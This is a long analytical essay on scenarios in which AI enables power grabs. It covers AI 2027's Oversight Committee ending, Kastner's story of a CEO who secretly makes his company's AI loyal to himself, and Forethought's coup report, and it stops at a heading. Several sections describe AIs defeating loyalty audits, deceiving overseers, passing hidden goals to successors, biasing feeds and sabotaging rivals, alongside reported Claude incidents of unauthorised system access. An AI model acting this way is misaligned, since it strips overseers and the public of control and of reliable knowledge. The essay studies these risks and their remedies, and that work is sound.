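In March 2028 the Vice President is running for President, and most voters want AI development to stop. Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world. The committee members support different candidates, but none of them can secretly consult it on a candidate's behalf because of the logs.

Some committee members argue that the sitting government should be able to ask the AI what policies people want, since the answers would help the public as well as the government's chances of re-election. Others reply that the same is true of the other candidates. The committee eventually gives both major parties the same access. Some members support this on principle. The members also face an implicit threat that somebody will go to the press, and they expect Congress, the courts and the public to react badly if a committee decides who wins the election.

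The agreement holds in September, although the President and several of his allies sit on the committee and few members support the opposition candidate. Safer-4 can write speeches for both candidates or for neither. When the President gets advice on how to handle a crisis, the opposition candidate gets the same advice and can try to stop the President from taking credit for the ideas.

Equal access to AI advice doesn't make the election equal, because only the government can act on the advice. Over the summer the administration agrees to a peace treaty with China that the two countries' AIs negotiated, and the Vice President goes from trailing badly to leading by five points. In May the public also gets a smaller version of Safer-4, which has undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. These instructions probably help the government, whose main weakness is its record on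 AI, and the equal-access agreement doesn't prevent this.

At town hall meetings, voters ask who controls the AIs. The Vice President mentions a group of national security experts and technocrats but gives no details. The opposing candidate wants Congress to have control instead of an unelected committee, and the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow. This satisfies most of the public, and the Vice President wins the election easily.

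Harms finds the calm election hard to believe. If AI is going well and the government is this involved, Harms expects the sitting president to try for a third term, which would either break up the cooperation or lead him to have the AIs do whatever is necessary to keep him in office. More generally, Harms doesn't see what would keep the political balance stable under international tension, fears of oligarchy and claims that owning an AI is slavery. These objections to the ending's politics would apply even if the alignment work had succeeded.

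### Prosperity under the committee

The public treaty is a decoy. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is misaligned and secretly offers to betray its own government. It and Safer-4 write the decoy to hide their real agreement, which divides up the resources of outer space and gives Safer-4 the larger share. Safer-4 reports all of this accurately to the White House. Both countries then begin replacing their chips with ones that run only treaty-compliant AIs. The two systems design a new AI, Consensus-1, for this purpose, and its duty to enforce the real agreement takes precedence over any later order.

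By 2029 many diseases are curable, and a basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty even in developing countries. Inequality grows enormously, and even the richest tycoons rank below the tiny circle of people who control the AIs. The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system, which it mostly uses against real crime. Around 2030 the AIs help protesters in China carry out a bloodless coup, and democratic elections follow. Countries then join a world government that has the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control. People begin to settle the solar system. Kokotajlo and colleagues think most people would do very well in the long run compared with what they expected in 2025.

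AI 2027 bluntly describes who holds power in the slowdown ending. Its short summary calls the ending an "OpenBrain Committee takeover" and adds that the committee thankfully uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world. A footnote identifies the committee members with the "Conditioners" imagined by C. S. Lewis, who can shape all later generations as they please.

AI 2027 argues that a committee with this much power can't coexist with democracy indefinitely. People would eventually understand how much control it has and demand it back. The committee would then have to give up that control or end democracy, and AI 2027 treats both as plausible. Members who want power widely shared might alert Congress, whose involvement could lead to broader public control. But other members might be ambitious, or might have done illegal things during their rise and fear what superintelligent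 investigators would find. The AI could also offer them an unusually easy way to keep power, perhaps without violence and while preserving the outward forms of democracy. AI 2027 suggests that the decisive struggle would probably have already taken place in 2028, because Safer-4 could have foreseen all this. By 2030 the members would know whether their hold on power was secure, even if nobody else did.

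The group does not recommend the ending. They wrote it second, as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point, and say they disagree with many of the choices in it. According to podcast host Luisa Rodriguez's summary of a 2025 interview, Kokotajlo called it a "terrifying path". In the July 2026 interview, he said that a single giant army of AIs under a tiny group would be really bad, and that having several armies might not be enough if "a dozen CEOs and three presidents" got together, which is close to a description of the Oversight Committee. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that his group's later proposal would spread power across more companies and countries.

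### What a majority could do

The logs protect a member from colleagues who plot in secret, but not from a majority vote. On a committee of ten to twenty people, a majority is six to eleven. If they ordered the AI to find a way of forcing the others out, the others could read the order in the logs, but it would outrank anything they told the AI individually. The ban on changing future AIs' goals wouldn't protect them either, since it covers only changes made without approval.

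Kokotajlo and colleagues require the full committee to approve changes to the specification, but they don't say whether every member has to agree. If a majority is enough, as few as six people could make the AI serve them. If every member has a veto, no faction can rewrite the specification to serve itself, but a single member could also block an amendment that put Congress in charge. A veto over changes to the specification also wouldn't block orders that a majority gives under it.

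The outvoted members could still go to the press or Congress. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that Congress would be nearly powerless against a united committee, whose AIs run much of the government, industry and the military, but that a split committee could not use the AIs for just one side. The committee's rules do not guarantee this, because the AIs must follow a formally approved order even when some members object. The argument would be stronger if such orders needed near-unanimity, or if the AIs refused to help anyone subvert Congress. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest similar limits that are not among the committee's four rules: developers could train AIs to follow the rule of law, test military systems extensively to ensure they won't help with a coup, and have them stay out of a genuine constitutional crisis.

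The rules also don't fix who sits on the committee. Many of the officials presumably owe their posts to the President, who could replace those who vote the wrong way. AI 2027 mentions that a power-hungry faction might purge members who object.

Mutual monitoring works best when members want different things. For example, a chief executive who used to run a rival company has a strong reason to look for signs that OpenBrain's leaders are cheating. But all the members benefit from the committee's monopoly, and monitoring each other gives little protection against something they all want.

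### People without a seat

The President has an electoral mandate, but the committee as a whole does not, and its members mostly avoid the question of whom they should serve. They do ask Safer-3 whether the specification could weigh everyone's interests equally, whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, and whether there should be safeguards against the committee itself, but then they return to matters that seem more pressing.

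Foreigners have even less influence than American voters. Early in 2028, Safer-3 sets out the options for dealing with China, including a deal that would lower the risk of war. The President consults the committee and chooses to try to win outright, although the AI has warned that this could lead to nuclear war. Nobody involved in the decision represents the people in China, Europe or Africa who might die as a result. They also have no say in the later bargain, though it is better for them than a war.

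A government seat on the committee is also a weak guarantee that the public's interests will prevail. Kokotajlo said in 2026 that government audits of AI companies would help with oversight of the companies but shift the problem back to the government, because a president might secretly order the AIs to be loyal to him in a constitutional crisis. He wants outsiders to be able to see how companies train their AIs. In the slowdown ending, Congress, the courts and the press can't read the committee's logs.

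By 2029 ordinary people have superintelligent advisers on their phones, which could in principle help them work out who runs the country. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the committee would be subverting democracy if it permanently denied people honest AI to hide its power. But the advisers answer honestly "except on certain topics". If the committee's power is one of those topics, the happy ending may already fail their test for democracy. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a comparable case to 80,000 Hours, in which power is quietly entrenched and voters go along with the system because they are getting rich.

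### Rules and character

The committee's rules give members the information they need to stop an abuse, but some members also have to want to stop it, or at least fear a colleague who does. Without shared logs, the President's allies could have Safer-3 plan the Vice President's election campaign in secret, and the idealists on the committee wouldn't know to object. Even with the logs, nobody would object to the campaign advice if every member supported the Vice President.

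Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute much of the outcome to luck and character. They describe the ending as their best guess at how people could muddle through, helped by rude awakenings, intense technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles". Even the committee's mix of members is partly an accident, because the rival executives are there only because OpenBrain needed their companies' computing power. It will not need anything from their successors. None of the four rules covers who replaces a member who retires or dies, so a later committee could keep all four and have nobody on it who would object.

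## A chief executive who takes control unnoticed: a scenario from 2025

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project published a scenario by Alex Kastner in which a chief executive makes his company's AI secretly loyal to himself before any committee exists to stop him. Nobody does this in the slowdown ending of AI 2027. Kastner borrows AI 2027's fictional company OpenBrain, its series of Agent models and its timetable, but thinks the same thing could happen on a slower timetable. The main new assumption is that the chief executive is hungry for power and takes it when he gets the chance.

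### The executive's reasons

By July 2027 OpenBrain is running hundreds of thousands of AI copies that program better than any human. Its chief executive founded the company hoping to cure cancer, fix the climate and perhaps make people immortal, and he thought the easiest way was to build something smarter than himself. He is sure that superintelligence is close, and he is frustrated that the government still regards AI as a fairly normal technology.

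He also worries that when the government changes its mind, officials might nationalise OpenBrain, regulate it out of existence or use its AI for their own political ends. Kastner mentions the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who lost his security clearance once the government no longer needed him and he had started to oppose nuclear proliferation. The executive wants a good future for humanity and also likes being in control. Both are reasons not to let the government push him aside, and he may not know himself which motive is stronger. A purely public-spirited executive might make the same speeches against regulation, so colleagues can't learn much about his motives from them.

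### A loyalty planted in August 2027

The executive can't retrain an AI himself and doesn't dare ask his engineers for something that might be treason. But he has private access to a helpful-only version of Agent-3, the AI that already does most of the company's software research, and this version keeps no record of their conversations. At first he only asks whether the plan is feasible, and it seems more feasible the more they discuss it.

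In August he hears growing calls in Washington for more oversight and gives the order. The company's internal monitoring is weak because its leaders feared that better security would slow them down, and the monitoring is off while the AI does the work. Once Agent-4 is in use, it appears to follow OpenBrain's specification, but its real goal is to advance the executive's interests, and nobody else knows this.

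The executive tells himself that he can decide later whether to use the loyal AIs. This makes the first step much easier, because he can think of it as insurance against a bad government. It is also the only step he has to take alone, since from then on he has a superhuman ally.

### Oversight arrives and the rivals disappear

Later in 2027 the President sets up an Oversight Committee of government and company representatives, who vote on OpenBrain's decisions. The executive gets one seat and loses his special access to the company's systems, so he looks much weaker. Some of the other members consider grabbing more power, but Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. It also builds its successor, Agent-5, and makes it loyal to the executive too.

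In early 2028, OpenBrain has a comfortable lead of three to six months over its American rivals, but their AIs still compete with Agent-5 for influence and limit what it can do without being detected. The executive may also have lied or broken the law on other occasions and not want those AIs to investigate. Agent-5 and the committee persuade the government to combine all American computing power in one project, supposedly to stay ahead of China. As in the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act to do this.

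The rival chief executives dislike OpenBrain's leader and suspect him more than anyone else does. They demand that their own AIs examine Agent-5 for hidden loyalties, and the government agrees. Agent-5 recognises the tests and defeats them. The rivals remain unconvinced, but officials attribute their suspicions to envy, which is partly true. The race with China also makes it unthinkable to stop using the best AI available. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the same jealous colleagues restrain each other, but here they have no evidence to act on.

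### Ruling behind a president

By late 2028 businesses, government departments and the armed forces all use Agent-5. Anyone ambitious asks it for advice, so nobody finds it odd that it writes the executive's speeches and tells him what to post online. But it gives him and his allies slightly better help than it gives everyone else, and occasionally sabotages one of his rivals at an important moment. It also runs most social media algorithms, or writes their code, and slightly favours good news about him. Many people come to see him as the most competent public figure around. One of his political allies wins the presidential election and makes him a special adviser.

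The chief executive gradually replaces the President's other advisers with his own people. Kastner compares him to a shogun, one of the military rulers who governed Japan in the name of a powerless emperor. When China wants to divide the Earth and space into spheres of influence, its diplomats negotiate with him first, and the two heads of state then hold a ceremony. The public finds out slowly, at a pace Agent-5 chooses. The President mishandles a crisis and the executive resolves it. Congress passes a disastrous law, then backs down when he urges it to. People first joke about his power and later accept it.

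Kastner thinks this kind of quiet entrenchment is more likely than a military coup, because a coup would cause turmoil and resistance even if a superintelligence helped the plotters. The executive could also take office legally. A footnote describes him following the path of Gerald Ford, who became president in 1974 without having been elected president or vice president.

People in this future live in peace and prosperity, with new medicines and technology. Kastner warns that a real dictatorship of this kind could be far more repressive and could even commit genocide. Even in the mild version, one man controls most of the future, including much of space, where he heads a new government department.

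### What the estimates mean

Estimates by members of the AI Futures Project of the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2 to 20 percent, provided that AI itself does not take over. These are judgements, since there are no past cases to count, and they differ by a factor of ten even among people who work closely together.

The proviso makes the overall chance smaller. Someone who thought AI takeover was as likely as not would halve the figures, to between 1 and 10 percent. The estimates cover only a lone chief executive, and the team thinks the chance is higher if small groups are included. But the estimates also cover every way a chief executive might use AI to become dictator, so the probability of Kastner's specific scenario must be lower.

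### Giving an AI goals that nobody can check

The scenario assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check which goals it has. If a reliable check existed, the rivals would discover the loyalty in 2028 and the plot would probably fail. According to the AI Futures Project, people in the field often hold both views, especially at the leading companies, while safety researchers tend to be more pessimistic about giving AIs the intended goals. Kastner is pessimistic too, writing in a reply to a reader on the project's blog that we don't know how to align a superintelligence even to a single person.

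The premises are in tension because people usually learn to make something by checking how it turned out. Suppose an engineer trains ten versions of a model by ten methods and can't tell which are loyal. The engineer then has no good reason to prefer one method to another.

The premises are compatible, though, because one is about an AI's goals and the other is about what people can find out about those goals. A training method could work even if nobody can confirm that it has, in which case the executive is lucky. Developers might also test a method on weaker models, whose goals they can check, and then use it on stronger ones. That would give them some confidence, but a stronger model might differ in a way that matters, such as being better at pretending.

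The executive also knows what loyalty he ordered, whereas an auditor has to look for any loyalty to anyone. He can test the AI by asking for favours that only a loyal system should grant, but an AI that was using him would grant them too, as long as it still needed him.

The tension nearly disappears if good tests exist and the company fails to use them, a possibility the AI Futures Project allows for. Developers could have learned how to align AIs by checking their goals, and a secretive company in a hurry could then skip those checks on the one model that mattered. This seems to be the most believable version of August 2027, and ordinary rules could prevent it. But it does not explain the rivals' audit the following year, when hostile experts are looking as hard as they can, so that part of the scenario requires an AI that can defeat good tests.

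The scenario also requires alignment to be easy enough for one company to solve in a hurry. If solving it took a slowdown coordinated by the government, Kastner expects that officials would be closely involved inside the company and would get in the way of a plot.

### What the evidence from 2026 says about the premises

So far, developers cannot reliably give AIs the goals they intend. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and in August the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported a further incident from its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In October, Anthropic's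 *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

Such lapses would alarm an executive who was secretly taking control. In the scenario, Agent-4 and its successors have to deceive everyone else for years without one conspicuous mistake, and an AI that acts recklessly to finish a small task is poorly suited to that. But the lapses come from 2026 models, and the scenario assumes that somebody solves the problem in time.

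The premise about checking looks stronger. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how far people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their limits. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced a report, based on 25 expert interviews, on how oversight might degrade. The institute then tracked the question in its tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

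OpenAI's researchers have reached a similar conclusion about one important method, reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examines how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what their written reasoning shows. Both abilities make the written text less useful to an overseer, and ordinary progress in training tends to increase them. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way.

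These findings mostly concern whether an overseer can catch an AI doing something wrong. Agent-4 does little that looks wrong at first, so an overseer would have to discover its loyalty by testing it or examining its internal workings. How well researchers can do that with existing models is a separate question, but the general trend favours the executive.

### How few people are watching

Kastner also assumes that few people are left to notice anything suspicious, because AIs do most of the research. Anthropic's figures give some idea of how close a real company is to this. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and in the third quarter, code contributed per engineer per day was over 45 times the 2024 average. Both figures come from a filing with the US securities regulator, which the Chinese financial news site 金融界 summarised in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*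 (2026).

If engineers spent as much time checking code as they did in 2024, each line would get about one forty-fifth as much attention. AI tools can do some of the checking, and much of the code has nothing to do with a model's goals. But as a company relies more on AI reviewers, it has a greater need to know whom they serve.

Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports for the Associated Press that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from nothing in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Claude was involved in about 90 percent of the work, usually under closer direction. Roughly 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering.

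So the premise was only partly true in 2026, when people still directed most of the research. In Kastner's story, AIs run most of it by July 2027. Claude's share would pass half in early 2027 if it kept growing by 26 points every six months, but nobody knows whether that growth will continue. The measure is also Anthropic's own, and leading a task under supervision is not the same as running a research programme.

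Outsiders can confirm some of this but see little of the detail. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the company in the autumn with a high level of access. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. This is a reasonable compromise for protecting trade secrets, but the public has to trust the few people who saw the evidence.

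### Would people notice the persuasion?

Some readers of the scenario doubt that slightly biased feeds and slightly better advice could put one man in charge of the world. Many powerful people push hard for other leaders, and they would probably notice if they kept losing for no obvious reason. A social media company controlled from abroad might already be able to promote a favoured candidate, but it is hard to believe it could install one unnoticed.

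One of these readers guesses that subtle manipulation could multiply the odds of success by ten at most. That would raise a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruling the world to only about one in a hundred, and a one-in-ten chance to slightly better than even. But an executive with a one-in-ten chance was already dangerous before he planted any secret loyalty, so that loyalty is not the main problem.

Kastner replies that the executive, unlike a random person, starts out rich, famous and well connected, and can take credit for real benefits that Agent-5 brings. Agent-5 also acts through huge numbers of copies at once, can adjust what it tells each person, and knows what every important politician wants. The same reader accepts that manipulation would be more likely to work if the AI were vastly better than people at politics, as Agent-5 is meant to be.

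It is unclear how far such skill would go. There is much less evidence that it could make a particular senator do a particular thing than that it could slightly shift the opinions of large groups. But the executive doesn't depend on public opinion alone. By the time he needs it, the government relies on his AI for advice and the armed forces use weapons that it designed. People might notice that he is suspiciously lucky but, like his rivals in the story, be unable to prove anything.

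### Would an accomplice talk?

Kastner's executive needs hardly any knowing accomplices, unlike past conspirators, who needed many people, any of whom could have gone to the police. AIs do the skilled work, and the employees who help him don't know what it is for. In a footnote, Kastner considers a version with knowing accomplices, such as the company's heads of security and alignment. Recruiting them would give the plotters more ways to access the company's systems and leave fewer people who might expose them, although powerful AIs may make human allies largely unnecessary. Kastner leaves open which version is more likely, and notes that many of today's best-known authoritarian regimes look more like the work of one person than of a small group.

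The reply works only if the company lets its chief executive act alone. If several people with different loyalties had to approve any change to a model's training or monitoring, he would need to persuade or deceive all of them. He might then have to recruit real accomplices, and would again run the risk that one of them would talk.

### Would the AI betray him?

The executive could also be wrong about whom Agent-4 serves. If it had goals of its own and found an ambitious human useful, it would flatter him, get rid of his rivals and help him into government, as a loyal AI would, until it no longer needed him. The AI Futures Project points out that he can't inspect Agent-4's goals any better than others can, so he may have to be unreasonably confident to go ahead. The group hopes this will deter people from trying.

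His plan makes the danger worse because it requires an AI that deceives its overseers and secretly passes its goals to its successor. An AI that can pass on loyalty to him this way can probably pass on any other goal. He also can't ask the company's safety researchers to check the result without revealing what he has done. Even an honest attempt to make the AIs obey him could go wrong over several generations of AIs. In a June 2026 report on AIs that build their own successors, quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic warned that rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood".

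Fear of betrayal would probably deter a cautious person who understood all this, but it may do less to deter someone who believes the government is about to take his company and has spent weeks discussing the plan with an AI that never objects. The possibility of betrayal is little comfort to everyone else, because a betrayal ends in AI takeover. The team's estimate of 2 to 20 percent leaves out that outcome, so the chance that a chief executive tries something like this could be higher than the chance that one succeeds.

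### A loyalty written into the specification

An AI can also favour the chief executive without being secretly loyal to him. Its specification might include this preference, or might be vague about what to do when the company's leaders disagree, which would allow training to settle the matter in his favour. The AI Futures Project suggests that employees who noticed might do nothing because they were loyal to him or felt powerless to intervene. The public might see only a summary of the specification, with this part left out. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog at the time, companies did not have to publish a specification or even have one.

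The AI's instructions might include a sentence telling it to treat the chief executive's reading of company policy as final whenever the policy is unclear. Normally this would settle arguments about expense claims and release dates. But if the board tried to dismiss him and he said the vote broke the company's rules, the AI would side with him. Lawyers might need months to decide who was right, and the superintelligence would work for him in the meantime.

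This variant avoids much of the tension between the two premises. The executive does not need to hide a goal from the company's tests, because the tests measure whether the AI follows the specification, and the specification favours him. The whole alignment team helps make him the AI's principal, perhaps without thinking of it that way. If the team's methods work, he also has less reason to fear betrayal than someone who planted a secret loyalty.

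The plan's weakness is that it relies on a written text. A director, journalist or inspector who obtained the full version could read the sentence and ask who wrote it, which is much easier than discovering a goal inside a model. The plan therefore depends on people not asking, or being unable to act on the answer. It seems at least as plausible as the secret version, because it requires less of the technology and may not be illegal.

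A few people with exclusive access to the most capable AIs, or control of the computers that run them, could also use that advantage to keep and extend it, even if the AIs had no special loyalty to anyone. The executive had such access through his private helpful-only model, and his plan would have been much harder without it.

### The remedies Kastner proposes

Kastner thinks that a government that was concerned enough could stop insiders from making AIs loyal to themselves, and that this would be much easier than preventing misalignment. That seems right for August 2027, when one person has to get past controls that a company knows how to build. It is much less true once a loyal superintelligence is helping him.

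Transparency should come first, so that governments and the public can see what happens inside AI companies. Publishing the full specification would help most in exposing the open variant, but it would do little to expose a secret loyalty, because Agent-4 appears to follow the specification. Some of this transparency had begun by late 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Whether such evaluators could catch a chief executive depends on whether he can limit what they see or send them away.

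Kastner's more ambitious proposal is tamper-proof oversight of every employee, including the chief executive. It would have to be in place by the time AIs can hide their goals and align their successors. Kastner adds that a more mature company would give its chief executive only the access he needs and would require several people to authorise sensitive actions. These are ordinary security practices, but they are awkward to impose on someone who can dismiss the security staff. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever similarly argued, in an email that later came out in court, against creating "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to", whatever the person intended.

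Kastner also suggests requiring every sufficiently powerful AI to follow the specification. Under that rule, the executive would not have had a private assistant that never refused. A company might still have to allow closely supervised exceptions for safety testing, but none for its chief executive.

No single person or AI should understand the whole monitoring system. It should have many independent layers, so that someone who gets past one still faces the others. In the story, the executive's AI assistant knows the company's development process very well because its job is to keep him informed about it. A company could divide that knowledge between several systems, but its chief executive would then know less about his own business, and he would have to agree to this arrangement before he had any reason to object.

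## Insiders who seize a state: the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups

Kastner's chief executive never uses force, because controlling a president from behind the scenes is enough for him. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers people who do. It assesses the risk that a small group, or even one person, uses AI to seize a state, and argues that this could happen in an established democracy. It identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most concerning.

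The report concerns AI that is better than the best human experts at the skills most useful for taking power, such as strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking. This AI would also control robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. No such AI existed when the report came out in April 2025, but many researchers and industry leaders thought it was plausible that it would exist within five or ten years.

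### The people a ruler needs

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview from August 2025, Davidson mentions a military coup in Ghana that met widespread discontent. The new rulers could not run the country without everybody else, so it eventually returned to a more democratic government.

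A ruler with sufficiently advanced AI could stay in power without other people's cooperation. Drones and robots could replace soldiers, and AI systems could replace civil servants. Strikes would achieve little because machines could do the strikers' work. The ruler could also replace the supporters who helped with the coup, so they would have no leverage afterwards.

The danger comes from machines that obey one person, openly or secretly, and from machines that only a few people can use. Automation alone does not create this danger, since an army of robots that reliably refused unlawful orders might protect a democracy better than human soldiers do.

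### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Singular loyalty means that an AI workforce openly obeys one leader or a very small group. Leaders have ordinary reasons to want this. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI company trains a system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits, but managers successfully argue that these would reduce productivity. The system will then follow unethical instructions if they are legal, which may include planting a secret loyalty in its successors. In AI 2027, the committee closes this loophole with a rule.

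In another example, a head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him. The developers train the robots to follow both him and the law, without making clear which comes first. The law may not settle the matter. Davidson told AXRP that the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control of the military, but it does not mention robot armies, and he could not be confident that a line-by-line reading would forbid a robot army that simply obeyed the president.

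An AI with a secret loyalty, such as Kastner's Agent-4, is like a human spy, except that developers can build a whole AI workforce from a few compromised systems. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them.

Exclusive access, in which only a few people can use the most capable AI, is dangerous even if the AI has no special loyalty to any of them. Rising development costs could reduce the number of companies at the frontier, or a government could merge them. Inside a company, a chief executive could keep the best system from most of the staff, citing security.

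Each of these conditions makes the others easier to bring about. A chief executive whose research AIs obey only him can have them build a secret loyalty into their successors without any employee knowing. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI can ask it how to hide such a loyalty, or how to persuade a government to adopt openly loyal systems. Secretly loyal AIs can create exclusive access by doing their best work for the person they serve and deliberately worse work for everyone else, even though everyone seems to have the same AI.

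### Nathan Reeves

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar use a story about a fictional project leader to show how these conditions can reinforce one another. In 2030 the US government puts the country's most advanced AI research under a single authority and gives Dr Nathan Reeves very broad powers to run it. The project is called Prometheus, which is also the name of the AI in Tegmark's story. Once the project has an AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AIs that answer only to him.

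As superintelligence approaches, Reeves fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon. He consults an AI adviser that nobody else can use, and it suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He gives the order, and each generation of AIs passes the loyalty to the next. Outside organisations test the systems but don't detect the loyalty, because the project is so far ahead of them. The armed forces adopt the systems. When the President tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

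Reeves does not set out to stage a coup. Replacing researchers with obedient AIs looks like efficient management, and he plants the loyalty because he distrusts other people's plans, much as Kastner's executive does. A safeguard designed only to detect people who plan to seize power would miss both steps.

The government also gives him a national monopoly and an obvious customer in the armed forces. A company's chief executive would have to beat the competition, or persuade a government to remove it, and then win the military's trust.

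### Routes for company insiders and heads of state

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. It also describes conventional coups and "backsliding", in which a head of state works within the political system to remove the checks on their own power.

| Route | What it depends on | Who is well placed to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | The armed forces adopt AI that puts one person's orders above the law | Heads of state and senior officers |
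| Secret loyalty | The armed forces adopt AI that secretly serves someone outside the chain of command | Leaders of the project that developed it |
| Hacking | The armed forces adopt AI that a far more capable attacker can take over | Anyone with exclusive access to the best AI |
| Secret build-up of force | AI can design and manufacture weapons without human workers | A company leader with a near monopoly, or an official who abuses procurement |
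| Conventional coup or backsliding | AI gives superior political advice or replaces officials who might refuse | Heads of state and senior officers |

A head of state can do much of this in the open. Davidson told AXRP that a president could give a legitimate-sounding reason for every step and defeat opponents along the way. The president would not need brilliant advice, since the value of a loyal robot army is obvious. But the president would have to intervene heavily in the development of the best AI to get exclusive access to it.

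A company's leaders have that access from the start but no authority over soldiers, so they would have to rely on secrecy, possibly for years. Someone might keep an old copy of a model and discover its hidden loyalty with a test devised after the company trained it. Davidson suspects that for much of the period of rapid AI progress, an executive who asked whether the plan would work might learn that he would probably get caught. Davidson thinks the staff who shape a model's final behaviour may be better placed than the chief executive to carry out the plot, especially if they cooperate with the staff who test it.

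A company could build up the force for a coup even if the military bought nothing from it. In Forethought's example, a company automates its own research and then most other work, replacing all its employees. It invents years' worth of technology in months, raises trillions of dollars, and builds huge numbers of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make weapons and takes over the capital.

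The company might have done nothing illegal before that order. Its factories are dangerous because of what they could make at short notice, whatever their owner originally intended. So a chief executive who had never thought of a coup might be able to carry one out on the day he was about to lose his company.

Companies have been involved in coups before. Davidson's example is the "banana republic", where an American fruit company arranged a military coup that helped its business. But such cases are rare and usually involve a rich foreign company in a poor country, so they are little evidence of whether a company could take over the powerful state where it is based.

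### Fifty billion workers

Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI that matches a human worker. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American works about 1,800, so each could do the work of almost five people, and together they could do the work of about 5 to 50 billion.

The number of copies is the project's total computing power divided by the power that one copy needs. Forethought assumes that an AI needs as much as a human brain, and estimates for the brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. At the lowest of these figures, 10 billion copies need 10²³ operations per second. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a common unit, performs roughly 10¹⁵, so the project would need about 100 million of them. The size of the workforce then depends mostly on which estimate of the brain is right:

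| Operations per second for one copy | Copies on 100 million H100s | Equivalent human workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 billion | 5 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 500 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 million | 50 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 5 million |

The headline figure of 5 to 50 billion covers only the top two rows. Forethought gives the full range, from 5 million to 50 billion, in a footnote.

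Recent data make the 100 million chips look attainable. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and its computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate it would pass 100 million around the end of 2028. Epoch AI also finds that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If OpenAI's total grew only 2.5-fold a year, it would still reach 100 million during 2030.

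Chip counts may understate growth in the capacity to run AI agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Money could be a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, with compute spending growing fourfold annually. Three more years of that growth would bring the bill to more than $2.5 trillion a year. A company could afford this only if AI had already begun to earn a good part of the roughly $50 trillion the world pays for human labour each year. The project would also have to use nearly all its computing power to run copies, leaving little for training new models.

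The power needed per copy is still the least certain input, because nobody has yet built an AI that can do everything a top expert does and measured how much power it uses. But much of Forethought's argument would hold even if this estimate were far off. About 20 million people worldwide work full-time in research and development. In the middle row of the table, one company would have 25 times as much labour as all of them combined. Even in the bottom row, it would have a quarter as much labour as they do, and its AIs would be more skilled than most human researchers.

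All this labour is mental, so it can't do physical work such as guarding a parliament. Forethought quotes a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after mass production. It also says robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every physical task. Even with billions of artificial engineers, a company would still have to build the robots.

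### Whether any company has a commanding lead

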